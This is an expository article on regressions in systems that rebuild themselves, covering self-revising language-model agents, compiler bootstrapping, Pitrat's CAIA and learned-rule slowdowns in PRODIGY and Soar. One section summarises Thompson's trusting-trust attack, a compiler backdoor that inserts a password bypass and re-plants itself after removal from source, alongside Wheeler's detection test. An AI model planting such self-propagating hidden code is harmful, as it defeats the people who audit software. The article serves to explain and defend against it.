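# Severe regressions in systems that generate their own methods

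## What bootstrapping is and how regressions are counted

Bootstrapping means building each version of a system with the help of the version before it. Programmers have long written compilers this way, and AI researchers now apply the idea to language-model systems that write their own instructions, tools and training examples. Such systems can improve without a person rewriting them, but a change that helps with one problem may stop them from solving another. A regression is a task that the system solved before a change and fails after it.

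In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) followed one such system through five rounds of self-revision. A language model worked through 80 tasks, a mix of command-line jobs and hard exam questions in mathematics and physics. After every 20 tasks, a procedure named AHE used the record of successes and failures to rewrite the program around the model. The first version solved 34 of the 80 tasks and the last solved 43, a net gain of 9, with 13 tasks gained and 4 lost. One of the lost tasks was reorganising a large text dataset into new files, which the first version and the versions saved after rounds one, two and three had all solved.

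Comparing only the two endpoints misses a severe regression between them. The version saved after round four solved 6 of 80 tasks. A component that inserts reminders into the model's conversation had started writing messages in a format the rest of the program could not read, and 66 attempts ended in an error. Round five fixed the format, and the system immediately solved most of the lost tasks again.

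### Building a system with its own earlier version

The French AI researcher Jacques Pitrat thought of bootstrapping as a matter of time. An object cannot help to make itself before it exists, but a series of objects can each help to make the next, better one. Porcheron (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA*, explains this with the classic case of a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can execute. Suppose someone wants a compiler for a language L that is itself written in L. The construction goes in stages:

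1. Choose a small part of the language, L0, which might have only one kind of loop. Write a compiler for it, C0, directly in the machine's own language.
2. Extend L0 to a somewhat larger language, L1. Write a compiler for L1 using only what L0 offers. This compiler, C1, is so far just a text.
3. Run C0 on C1. The output, C2, is the L1 compiler in a form that the machine can run.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with L1 now in the place of L0, until the language has grown into the whole of L.

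Bootstrapping ends with a compiler for L, written in L, that can compile its own source code. People still write the source code for each compiler, and the older compiler translates it. Because the older compiler produces every instruction of the new one, a fault in it can pass into the new compiler even when the new source code is flawless.

Pitrat applied the procedure to rule systems, where knowledge is written as if-then statements and a program called an inference engine applies them. Rules can also be about other rules, in which case they are called meta-rules. Porcheron gives the example that, of two rules, the one with fewer conditions is easier to evaluate. A crude starter engine runs the first meta-rules in the order they are listed, and these help produce a better engine that works out an efficient order itself. Pitrat's system CAIA and Porcheron's thesis experiments implement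 this idea.

Language-model systems run a similar loop. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes it for written instructions. The system attempts some training tasks with its current instructions and collects feedback, such as the attempts that failed. An editor uses that feedback to revise the instructions. The revision replaces the current version only if it passes a check. A check that a proposed change must pass before it becomes part of the system is called an admission test. Each version in the resulting chain is called a generation. The same loop also works for revising the agent's program or a collection of training examples from which the next model learns.

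The earlier version contributes less here than in the compiler case. It supplies a record of its successes and failures, and the editor writes the new version. In Piao and colleagues' experiments, the editor is the same language model that attempts the tasks, so a blind spot in that model can affect the attempt, the diagnosis and the repair.

A self-generated method is a rule, program, skill, prompt or training example that the system wrote and then uses to solve problems. This excludes a report that an agent writes for its user and never reads again, and a checklist that a person typed in. In a hand-built system, people write and maintain the solving methods. Systems often combine self-generated and hand-written methods. For example, the compiler chain starts from a hand-written C0, and one of the procedures that Piao and colleagues test starts from a guide that a person wrote.

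### Agents, harnesses and skills

A language model on its own takes in and produces text. To fix a bug in a codebase, it needs a harness, which is a program that supplies its prompts, tools and control flow. The harness shows the model the files, runs the commands it proposes, returns the output and decides when the job is finished. The model and harness together make an agent.

The harness can be tiny. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, started from one with a core of about 100 lines of Python. The harness still matters a good deal. With the same model, their different harnesses solved between 82% and 96% of a sample of 50 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench.

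A skill is a set of stored instructions or code that an agent loads to perform a kind of task, such as editing spreadsheets. An agent's collection of skills is its skill library. Zheng and colleagues count stored skills as part of the harness, while Piao and colleagues treat skills as separate, holding the harness fixed and varying only the skill. The narrower definition of the harness makes regressions easier to trace, because a bad skill can harm performance on the tasks that use it, while a bad harness can harm performance on every task.

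### Regression and brittleness

Machine-learning researchers also call a regression a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an item that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of items tested. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the same term but divides only by the number of items the old model got right. If the old model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new one fails 8 of those 60, the rate is 8% by the first definition and 13.3% by the second. Published rates are therefore hard to compare without checking the denominator.

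Brittleness is the tendency of small changes to cause many or severe regressions. Measuring it requires making a range of small edits and counting what each one breaks, because a single score can't show how a system responds to edits.

A system can perform well and still be brittle. Zhao and colleagues took a harness that solved 96% of the 50 bug-fixing tasks and added one rule that another harness had acquired while adapting to test writing. The rule rejects any submission that changes files other than test files. Fixing a bug requires changing the source code, so the score fell to 0%. Adding a set of reminders about time and repeated failures instead left the score at 96% but made the agent slower. The harmful rule came from a real run of self-revision, though one rule cannot show how often such rules arise. A system can also be weak but stable, for example if it solves 30 out of 100 tasks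 and still solves the same 30 after twenty updates.

People also use "brittle" for systems that fail on unusual inputs, whereas a regression is a failure on the same input after the system has changed. Zhao and colleagues encountered this kind of brittleness too. All the test-writing tasks in their benchmark originally shared one sentence pattern, and a self-revised harness came to identify the tasks by that wording. Rephrasing a task could have made the harness misidentify it, with no change to the harness's code. The researchers paraphrased the tasks for their main experiments and no longer saw harnesses rely on the pattern.

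### Counting gains and losses in pairs

To see regressions, one has to compare the two versions task by task. For a fixed set of tasks:

change in pass rate = (tasks gained − tasks lost) / number of tasks

This is plain arithmetic, since tasks with the same outcome before and after cancel out. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, use the split to study learned skills. Take 100 tasks, of which the system solves 60 before a change and 62 after it:

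| | Solved after | Failed after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved before | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Failed before | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The pass rate rises by (10 − 8) / 100, or 2 percentage points. The totals show a small improvement, but the system is now broken for anyone who depended on one of the 8 lost tasks. A rise from 60 to 62 passed tasks is compatible with any number of losses from 0 to 38.

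A higher final score can come with a higher regression rate. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a procedure that revises agents and checks whether each proposed change causes any previously passed task to fail. Without that check, the procedure reached its highest final scores, but its regression rate rose from 3.1% to 14.8%.

A related measure is erosion, the drop in performance on old tasks caused by updates, measured in percentage points. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a harness reached 94% on bug fixing, but after five more rounds of revision aimed at building new features, it scored 32%, an erosion of 62 points. Like the pass rate, erosion can hide regressions. It is a difference between two averages, so gains on some old tasks offset losses on others. The table above, for example, shows 8 regressions but no erosion.

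Counting in pairs requires developers to rerun old tasks, which they store in a regression suite, a set of tests that checks whether earlier behaviour still works. They also need held-out tasks, which they use to measure performance but never to write or choose a change. A system that revises itself until it passes a fixed set of tests may have fitted itself only to those tests.

### Telling a regression from an unlucky run

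The count so far assumes that an agent either always solves a given task or always fails it. But the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, even though nothing has changed.

In *ComponentBench* (2026), one agent for operating computer interfaces ran twice on the same 278 tasks. It passed 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, giving about 24 apparent gains and 24 apparent regressions though the agent had not changed. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), three runs of one unchanged harness solved 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, but 20 of the tasks were solved in some runs and not others. The totals were stable because these changes largely cancelled out.

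Results vary between runs even with deliberate randomness turned off. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times per configuration on 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the variation persisted at temperature zero. Rounding in parallel computation and the way servers batch requests can change an occasional word. Two attempts typically diverge within the first few percent of their text and may then follow quite different strategies.

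A false regression occurs when an unchanged agent passes a task in one run and fails it in the next. If the task passes with probability p in each run, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% for a task that passes half the time and just under 5% for one that passes 95% of the time. In the robot study, any given task had a probability of about 0.26 of changing its outcome between two identical runs, so 100 such tasks would produce about 13 false losses and 13 false gains. The worked example had only 8 losses and 10 gains, so all 8 regressions could be noise if those numbers came from one run of each version.

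Running both versions several times on the same tasks and comparing pass counts helps distinguish regressions from chance. Suppose each version gets eight attempts at a task. A fall from 8 passes to 1 is very hard to explain by luck. If the nine passes were distributed at random over the sixteen attempts, the old version would get eight of them less than once in a thousand times. A fall from 8 passes to 5 is much easier to explain, since chance would produce a split that uneven one time in ten. A few drops of that size across a hundred tasks would not be surprising.

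How strongly a failure suggests a regression also depends on the task. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports eight runs of one agent on each of 150 tasks. The agent solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never, and only 21 had between two and six successes. A failure on one of the 77 is therefore a real warning, while a single failure on one of the 21 is almost uninformative.

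A regression in an agent is therefore better defined as a fall in its probability of passing. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) counts a regression when the new probability is below the old one by more than a chosen margin, and adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. Bhardwaj estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs for one check.

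Pooling results across tasks requires fewer runs but doesn't show which tasks regressed. In the robot study, the smallest average gain that 33 tasks could reliably detect was about 25 points with one run per task and 14 points with three. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares the edited agent with the unedited one on held-out tasks, using 48 fresh random starts per task and a plan fixed before the first run. Even many repeated runs leave some ambiguity about individual tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which gave each version of a small coding agent eight attempts per task, the most successful change raised the number of passes on 24 tasks, lowered it on 11 and left it unchanged on 93. Those 11 declines probably include both real regressions and bad luck.

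*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged harness on a set of games, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Noise on this scale makes small regressions hard to establish, but it is far too small to explain a fall from 96% to 0%.

### Where a change can enter

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lose earlier abilities through every channel by which they adapt (workflow, skills and tools, model, and memory). Sorting changes by which of four parts of the system they touch helps in tracing a regression, because the part changed largely determines how far the damage spreads.

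- **The generator.** This is the machinery that writes or runs the methods: a compiler, a set of meta-rules, or the harness of an agent that edits its own program. A fault here can reach every method that passes through it. The malformed messages in the case of Zheng and colleagues were a fault of this kind, which is why one formatting mistake took down most of the 80 tasks.
- **The set of methods.** The system adds or removes a rule or a skill and leaves the others as they were. Old tasks can still break, since the agent may now pick the new method where an old one worked.
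- **The text of one method.** Piao and colleagues caught a skill changing from an instruction to create a summary file when the task requires one to an instruction to create one always. The success rate rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 on new ones.
- **The model's weights.** These are the numbers inside a language model that training adjusts. When a system trains on examples it wrote itself, the change spreads over a great many of them, and no single line is left to inspect. *RSIGym* (2026) lets agents revise both their harness and their weights, and its best overall results came from agents that spent their effort on the harness and limited the weight updates that made performance worse.

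Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version after a change has proved harmful, is possible in all four places if someone has kept that version. In Zheng and colleagues' work, the version from one round before the collapse solved 42 of the 80 tasks. Going back to it would have recovered nearly everything but lost any improvements from the fourth round.

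## How faults spread when a system rebuilds itself

A faulty generator does lasting damage in a self-rebuilding system because one of the things it produces is the next generator. Compilers show the mechanism most clearly. Suppose a programmer adds an optimisation to a compiler's source code, and the optimisation contains a mistake: in certain loops, it leaves out the last pass. The fault then spreads in steps:

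1. The old compiler translates the new source correctly. The result, compiler A, has sound instructions of its own, but it cuts the last pass from the affected loops in every program it compiles.
2. A compiles the same source again. The result, compiler B, is now one of the damaged programs. Perhaps one of its shortened loops goes through the variables of a function and reserves memory for each. B then reserves no memory for the last variable.
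3. B compiles a spreadsheet program. The spreadsheet has shortened loops, as the faulty optimisation prescribes, and it also has a memory fault that nobody wrote.

B behaves differently from A even though nobody changed the source between them. A developer who looks for the memory fault in the memory-handling code won't find it, because the mistake is in how loops are handled.

### GCC's three-stage build

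The developers of GCC, a free compiler that builds much of the software on Linux, guard against such faults by compiling the compiler three times. Call its source code S:

- Stage 1 is the output when the C compiler already on the machine compiles S.
- Stage 2 is the output when stage 1 compiles S.
- Stage 3 is the output when stage 2 compiles S.

The build then compares the files of stages 2 and 3, ignoring details such as debugging information, and reports a failure if they differ.

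Stages 1 and 2 usually contain different machine instructions because different compilers translated them. But both come from S, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Stage 1 compiles S into stage 2, and stage 2 compiles S into stage 3, so stages 2 and 3 should match. If they don't, either the existing compiler mistranslated S when it built stage 1, or stage 1 mistranslated S when it built stage 2. This assumes that a compiler's output depends only on its input, and not on the time of day or where data sits in memory.

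In the loop example, A is stage 1 and B is stage 2. The comparison catches the fault if B handles anything in S differently from A. That is likely, because S is very large. Basile Starynkevitch, who has worked on GCC, put version 9.2 at about 5.6 million lines in *From CAIA to RefPerSys* (2020).

Stages 2 and 3 can be identical even when the compiler is wrong, because the comparison tests it on only one program. If GCC mistranslated a kind of arithmetic that its own source never uses, every stage would contain the same fault and the files would match. GCC's developers therefore also maintain a large regression suite of other programs. Stages 2 and 3 also match when every stage inherits a fault from the compiler originally on the machine, even though S itself may be flawless.

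### How a fault outlives its source code

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained this kind of inheritance in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. C programmers write a backslash and a letter for characters that are awkward to type, such as \v for the vertical tab, whose numeric code is 11. A line in the compiler has to turn \v into 11. If the compiler is itself written in C, that line can return '\v'. This works, though it looks circular, because the compiler that translates the line already replaces '\v' with 11.

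Only the first version of the compiler's source code needs to contain the number 11. The programmer builds a compiler from that version, then replaces the 11 in the source with '\v'. From then on the number exists only in the compiled program, and each compiled version copies it into the next.

Suppose, to adapt Thompson's example, that the programmer first typed 12, the code for a page break, instead of 11. After the switch to '\v', every later compiler is wrong even though the source is correct. Going back to last week's source does not help, because it contains '\v' too. To fix the compiler, someone has to write 11 into the source for at least one build.

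After someone corrects the source, one or two rebuilds usually remove an accidental fault from the compiled program, because the source now states the right behaviour. The fault can remain in the compiled program if the source relies on the existing compiler for something it does not state.

Thompson's main argument concerns a fault planted deliberately. An attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret way in when it compiles the program that checks passwords, and adds the whole change again when it compiles the compiler. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes the change from the source, but every later generation of the compiler still carries the change. Thompson concluded that you cannot establish that a program is trustworthy by reading its source code unless you also wrote everything that translated it.

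How much this matters in practice is debatable. *finding bottom turtle*, a blog post about building Linux from source, takes the pragmatic view that the attack is very hard to carry out. The hidden code has to affect its target without side effects in other programs, and keep working as people change the source around it. An accidental fault, such as the wrong code for \v, does not need that precision.

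### Checking with an independent compiler

*About Bootstrapping, and why it's important*, another programmer's blog post, claims that there is no reliable way to detect Thompson's hidden code, since the tools for inspecting a compiled program could be compromised as well. This is too pessimistic. David A. Wheeler published a test in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. It needs the compiler's source S, the suspect compiled program, and an independent compiler:

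1. Compile S with the independent compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its instructions will differ.
2. Compile S again with that result.
3. Compare the output with what the suspect compiler produces from S.

This uses the same reasoning as GCC's comparison, but one of the two lines of descent now starts somewhere else. The \v example shows why that matters:

| Compiler | What compiled it | Code it inserts for \v |
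| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing compiler | An older version, from the source with the typing error | 12 |
| Stage 1 | Existing compiler | 12 |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | 12 |
| Stage 3 | Stage 2 | 12 |
| First check build | Independent compiler | 11 |
| Second check build | First check build | 11 |

Stages 2 and 3 match, so GCC's comparison passes. The second check build differs from stage 3, which exposes the fault.

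The independent compiler can be slow and have bugs, as long as it translates S correctly and does not share the fault. Wheeler applied the test to a version of GCC, using an Intel compiler as the independent one, and the files matched. In an earlier trial on a small compiler called tcc, the files at first differed even though there was no attack. Wheeler traced the differences to ordinary defects, one of which left arbitrary contents in a few unused bytes.

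A match shows that the compiled program corresponds to its source, but the source can still be wrong. If S mistranslates some kind of arithmetic, both lines of descent will reproduce the mistake. The test also requires a source that exists apart from the compiled system and a second program that can translate it, and Jacques Pitrat's CAIA had neither.

### CAIA, a program that generated all of its own code

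CAIA (*Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle*, an artificial researcher in AI) solves problems that consist of a set of conditions to satisfy, such as Sudoku puzzles and magic cubes. It grew out of MACISTE, a rule system that Pitrat began in 1982. In *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, Quinqueton (2022) recalls a 1986 talk in which Pitrat described gradually replacing the instructions of MACISTE's inference engine with rules. Pitrat suggested measuring progress by a half-life, the time it takes to halve the number of remaining hand-written instructions.

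By the end none were left in CAIA's C code. Pitrat gave Starynkevitch a copy of the system in February 2016, and Starynkevitch and Chakravarti (2021), in *Le projet RefPerSys, un successeur potentiel du système Caia de Jacques Pitrat*, describe what it contained:

- 3,834 C files with 514,950 lines in all, each file defining one function that the others can call
- a single header file of about 3,980 lines, which declares the shared functions and variables and which every C file includes
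- 5,976 binary data files, in which CAIA stores its data, including the rules

CAIA can regenerate all of its C code in about half an hour. Pitrat grouped its rules into unordered sets called expertises. The command WU translates every expertise into C, compiles the result and links it into a new program. Another command does the same for a single expertise. The translation rules are also in expertises, so a full regeneration replaces the translator too. A mistake in a translation rule would therefore spread as in the compiler example. The first regeneration would put the mistake into the new translator, and the next would use that translator to translate every expertise.

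Pitrat had written most of these rules. The software company Yseop reports, in a blog post about a seminar Pitrat gave, that CAIA had programmed about 15% of its own modules. This is consistent with the C code being entirely machine-made if CAIA generated all the C text but wrote only a small share of the rules behind it. Most of CAIA's methods were therefore Pitrat's, translated into C by machine, and a minority were self-generated.

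To read a rule, the user had to ask CAIA to list it, because no text file contained the rules and Pitrat described the format of the binary files only in handwritten notebooks. The rules for listing and editing went through the same translator as all the others, so a bad regeneration could have broken the listing command and, with it, the normal way of finding out what had gone wrong. The user could also read the generated C, but it is hard to follow because it has very short names and no comments.

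The generated functions also exchanged data through large shared arrays, and they shared even variables such as j and k, which C programmers normally keep private to one function. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti object to this because it slows the program down. It also makes faults harder to contain, because a function that overwrites a shared variable at the wrong moment can cause an error in another function whose own code is correct. The arrays had fixed sizes, so enlarging one meant regenerating the entire system.

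GCC compiled the C code that CAIA generated. Pitrat told Starynkevitch that CAIA did not depend much on GCC because it used only a small part of the C language. But Starynkevitch found that compiling CAIA exercised about 80% of GCC's optimisation steps, so a fault in any of them could have affected CAIA.

### Comparing one generation of CAIA with another

CAIA had a rough counterpart to GCC's comparison. Two of its editing rules run diff, a standard Unix program that lists the lines in which two files differ. One rule compares a single generated file with the file of the same name in a neighbouring directory, and the other does this for a list of files. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti think Pitrat probably ran one version of CAIA in one directory while working on a newer one in another. The rules would have shown him how a change had affected the generated code.

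A difference between GCC's stages 2 and 3 is a warning sign, but a difference between CAIA's old and new files may be harmless. When CAIA regenerated the three files of its editing expertise, which took 40 milliseconds, the new files differed slightly from the old ones. An earlier generation of the translator may have produced the old files, in which case a difference is as normal as one between GCC's stages 1 and 2. Or the output may have depended on something other than the rules, such as the order in which CAIA happened to number its variables. Regenerating the files twice in a row would help to distinguish these explanations. If the two new copies matched, the translator would be consistent and the old files probably out of date. If they didn't, a person would have to read every difference and decide whether it mattered.

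A fault in CAIA's generated header file prevented the whole program from building on recent Linux systems, because every C file included that header. The current rules of C require programs to mark shared variables with the word "extern" in a header and to define each of them in only one place, but the generated header lacked the word. Starynkevitch wrote a small program by hand that corrects the header after CAIA generates it. CAIA's own rules are unchanged, so each regeneration brings the fault back and the correction has to run again. The failure arose because the requirements around CAIA had changed, not because CAIA had revised itself.

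One of CAIA's rules builds code modules with the file ending .dylib, which is specific to macOS. Starynkevitch, an experienced programmer who had discussed the system with its creator, Pitrat, spent several hours trying to change this to .so, the Linux ending, and did not succeed. This is evidence that CAIA was hard for outsiders to maintain, but it does not show that small changes broke the system.

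The listing also contains a comment warning users not to use the command "!", which starts one of CAIA's long autonomous runs, because "many modifications have been made, and they are not completed". The copy therefore contained an incomplete change, but this does not establish a regression, because nobody reports the command failing where it had worked before. Pitrat may have known of a specific breakage, or may only have wanted to keep half-converted parts from running together.

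### How Pitrat dealt with bugs

In *Artificial Beings* (2009), Pitrat counts about 1,500 successive versions of CAIA since 1985, more than one a week. He was what he calls the leader of the bootstrap, the person who decided when to make each step, analysed the results and modified the system.

Between changes, CAIA ran alone for more than a month at a time. Pitrat writes that several bugs occurred in each of these runs but that none stopped the system. CAIA broke out of any endless loop that a bug caused. It also identified which instructions were wrong, but Pitrat corrected them. These runs are evidence that a fixed version could cope with its own faults, but they give much less evidence about what happened when one version replaced another.

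The supervision came from a hierarchy of five agents, which Lucas (2022), in *La prise en compte des symétries dans CAIA*, lists:

- MALICE solves the problems.
- MONITOR checks whether MALICE is getting closer to a solution or going round in circles.
- MANAGER allocates resources and proposes experiments and new problems.
- ADVISOR checks whether MANAGER is choosing worthwhile tasks.
- ZEUS checks the other four and can restart MANAGER.

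Pitrat (2008), in *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist*, adds that MANAGER gathered the information needed to find a bug and searched the results for anomalies. These agents could catch a fault in one part of a running system. They offered less protection against a faulty translator, because it had produced all of them. The same mistake could have affected both MANAGER and the agent that checks MANAGER. Wheeler's test avoids this problem by using a compiler from outside the chain.

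According to Yseop's account, Pitrat tried not to break CAIA's ability to solve old problems when he added rules for a new one. CAIA could solve 230 families of problems by then, which would have made a good regression suite. But CAIA's regression rate is unknown, because none of these accounts gives the number of old problems that any change broke.

In a 1979 text that Porcheron quotes, Pitrat argued that a conventional program with all its knowledge built in would be gigantic and practically impossible to debug or modify. He wanted to supply knowledge as separate statements that people could easily add, remove or change. His argument supports using rules instead of fixed procedures, but it doesn't show how safely a system can regenerate itself from those rules.

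Starynkevitch and Chakravarti, who were designing RefPerSys as a successor to CAIA, warn of "metabugs", which can prevent the system from regenerating itself. Developers normally apply repairs through regeneration, so when it fails they have to go back to a saved version. The two also consider their 22,000 lines of hand-written C++ fragile, because so much of it repeats the same patterns and a person has to get every repetition right. As of 2021, they planned to generate this code instead but had not yet done so. A fault in the generator could spread to every copy of a pattern, but a single repair would also reach every copy at the next regeneration.

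### Working out which rules a change can reach

Porcheron's thesis, which Pitrat supervised, included a way to compute how rules affect one another. Porcheron wrote 500 meta-rules that compile a set of rules into efficient code. About 100 generated the starting language, and the other 400 analysed and compiled the final one. They built a graph of which rules influence which, split it into connected parts, put those parts in order, and chose an efficient way to execute the rules.

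Under one of the meta-rules, MR1, one rule influences another if its conclusion adds a fact about a relation that a condition of the other rule checks. Porcheron applies MR1 to a rule about friendship: if y is a friend of x, z is a friend of y, and z is over 20, then add z to the friends of x. This rule both checks friendships and adds them, so under MR1 it influences itself and could send the inference engine into a loop.

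Porcheron first tested the compiling meta-rules on the rule bases of a prototype expert system from a French electrical company. The rule bases ran much faster after compilation than under a conventional inference engine. Pitrat then said Porcheron should apply the meta-rules to themselves, and Porcheron did this with the roughly 40 that compile the conditions of rules. These then ran slightly faster than the starting version, in which a person had set the order of the rules and their conditions by hand. The result covers one round and measures only speed, so it shows that a rule system can run faster after compiling part of itself, but not how often doing so breaks anything.

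Porcheron used the influence graph for efficiency, but it could also help contain regressions. A developer could follow the links from a changed rule to list the rules that the change might affect, then retest the problems that depend on those rules. However, MR1 compares only relations, so it would link two friendship rules even if they never concern the same people. It also covers only facts that a rule adds, so deletions would need their own meta-rules. A rule can also harm another without sharing any relation with it, for example by using up the available time.

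The compiling meta-rules turn every rule into code, so a change to them would require retesting every rule. The graph can't narrow down which rules to retest in that case.

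## How adding a learned method can break tasks that already worked

A system that adds a new method can fail at tasks it used to solve, even if its old methods are unchanged. This happens in three ways. The system may spend so long checking whether the new method applies that it runs out of time. It may use the new method on a task that an old one would have solved. In a language-model agent, including the new method in the prompt may also change the model's answer, even if the agent never uses the method.

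Researchers ran into the time cost first, in the 1980s, with programs that learned rules from their own solutions.

### The utility problem

PRODIGY was a planning program that searched for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order. After solving a problem, it analysed its search and wrote control rules to steer later searches, for example by rejecting a choice that had led to a dead end. PRODIGY derived each rule logically from its description of the domain, so the rules were correct as long as the description was, but some of them still slowed the program down.

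Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, stated the condition for a useful rule: the total benefit of applying it must outweigh the total cost of testing whether it applies. The university lecture notes *Explanation-Based Learning* give Minton's formula:

utility = (average saving × application frequency) − average match cost

The average saving is the time the planner saves when it uses the rule. The application frequency is the probability that the rule applies when the planner tests it. The match cost is the time one test takes, which the planner spends whether or not the rule applies.

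Suppose a planner learns a rule that saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, applies in 1 test out of 100, and takes 5 milliseconds to test. The rule's utility is 200 × 0.01 − 5, or −3 milliseconds per test. On a problem where the planner tests the rule 1,000 times, the rule saves 2 seconds, but testing it takes 5 seconds. If the planner used to solve the problem in 58 seconds and has a limit of 60, it now needs 61 and fails. This is a regression, although the rule is correct and all the old rules are still there. With a different mix of problems, the same rule might apply in 1 test out of 20, which would raise its utility to +5 milliseconds per test and could make it worth keeping.

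The cost also builds up across a library, because the planner tests all its control rules at every state it visits. Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, call the result swamping and work out when it sets in. Say the planner visits N states without control rules and n states with them, spends time r at each state looking up possible actions, and spends an extra time m at each state testing the control rules. Learning makes it slower overall when

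(N − n) × r < n × m

For example, suppose the rules cut the search from 1,000 states to 100, and each state takes r = 1 millisecond to process. The rules save 900 milliseconds, but the planner must also test them at every state. If each test takes 0.05 milliseconds, K rules add 100 × 0.05 × K = 5K milliseconds. With more than 180 rules, the planner is slower than it was before learning, even though it searches a tenth as many states.

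Francis and Ram compare this with case-based reasoning, in which a program stores whole past solutions, retrieves one at the start of a problem and adapts it. The program retrieves once per problem instead of once per state. With the same numbers, it could hold 18,000 cases before retrieval took more time than it saved.

### Expensive chunks in Soar

In Soar, a rule-based system intended for general intelligence, a handful of rules could be enough to cause a slowdown. When Soar's rules do not settle what to do next, it sets up a subgoal and searches for an answer. It then writes a new rule, called a chunk, whose conditions are the facts that the answer depended on. When a later situation meets those conditions, the chunk supplies the answer and Soar skips the search. Soar's learning procedure only adds rules and never deletes or edits them.

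Tambe and Newell (1988), in *Some Chunks Are Expensive*, reported that individual chunks could add significantly to the time Soar took per step. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, then measured the effect on eight tasks. They separated the number of actions Soar needed from the time it spent matching rules for each action:

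| Task | Chunks learned | Actions fell by a factor of | Time per action rose by a factor of | Total match time, after ÷ before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magic-square | 5 | 6.6 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2 | 17 | 3.1 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| Waterjug | 11 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
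| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

Learning reduced the number of actions on every task, but on Magic-square, five new rules made matching take four times as long. Of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history, only the top four in the table had learned rules that were slow to match, so the table makes the problem look more common than it was.

Swamping comes from having many rules, but a single rule can also be very slow to match. Suppose a chunk recognises a route of eight steps across a grid. Its conditions are roughly that the current position connects to some point a, that a connects to some point b, and so on up to the goal. The matching program tries different combinations of points to see which meet these conditions. If every point has four neighbours, there can be 4^8, or 65,536, sequences to try. The search that produced the chunk may have examined only a few of them because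 other rules guided it towards the goal, but rules cannot guide the matching program, which always runs until it has finished.

The chunk takes a lot of computation to use because it is so general. It covers every eight-step route on the grid, including the ones the original search skipped for good reason.

### Restricting rules and deleting them

Tambe and colleagues wanted a guarantee that learning would never slow Soar down, so they restricted what its rules could express. Under this restriction, the work needed to match a learned rule, or chunk, has a linear bound instead of growing explosively. For example, a point can have one northern neighbour, one eastern neighbour and so on, but not several neighbours that are all just "connected", so every condition has at most one match. The resulting chunks are less general. A chunk for "north, north, east" doesn't apply to "east, north, north",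 so Soar may have to learn many more of them. The restriction also limits only the work of matching a chunk and doesn't guarantee that the chunk will be useful.

PRODIGY instead let its learning procedure write whatever rules it could. It kept a running total of the time each rule took and the time it was estimated to save, and deleted rules that took more than they saved. Zito-Wolf's review of Minton's book on the system (*Book Review*, 1991) reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. With those, it solved problems two to three times faster in three test domains, close to the speedup from hand-written rules.

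However, PRODIGY could rate rules incorrectly. Zito-Wolf notes that bad rules could dilute the savings credited to good ones. In *COMPOSER*, Gratch and DeJong (1992) describe two deeper faults in PRODIGY's estimates. It estimated a rule's saving from a single example and credited that amount every time the rule applied. It also treated rules as independent. Suppose two rules each take 6 seconds to test over a set of problems, and each would save the same 10 seconds of search. Either one alone saves a net 4 seconds, but together they take 12 seconds to test and still save only 10. According to Gratch and DeJong, these simplifications could leave PRODIGY with rules that made it up to ten times slower than it was with none.

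The program COMPOSER added one rule at a time, and only after the rule had shown a benefit over enough problems to reach a chosen level of statistical confidence. After each addition, it discarded its statistics on the remaining candidates, because the new rule might have changed their value. In one of three test domains, where PRODIGY's rules were known to do harm, COMPOSER added no rules.

Hand-written rules can also be slow to match. Tambe and colleagues say this was less of a problem in practice because a programmer could analyse a slow rule and rewrite it, whereas Soar had nothing that inspected its chunks after it learned them. On this account, self-generated rules were riskier mainly because nobody reviewed them.

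### Over-general rules and unearned credit

An over-general rule can also keep a system from finding the right answer. In Soar, a chunk (a learned rule) that fires prevents the subgoal from arising. If the chunk lacks a necessary condition, it will fire in some situations where its answer is wrong, and Soar will never start the search in which its older rules would have found the right one. The lecture notes describe a milder version of this, in which broad rules mask more efficient special-case rules.

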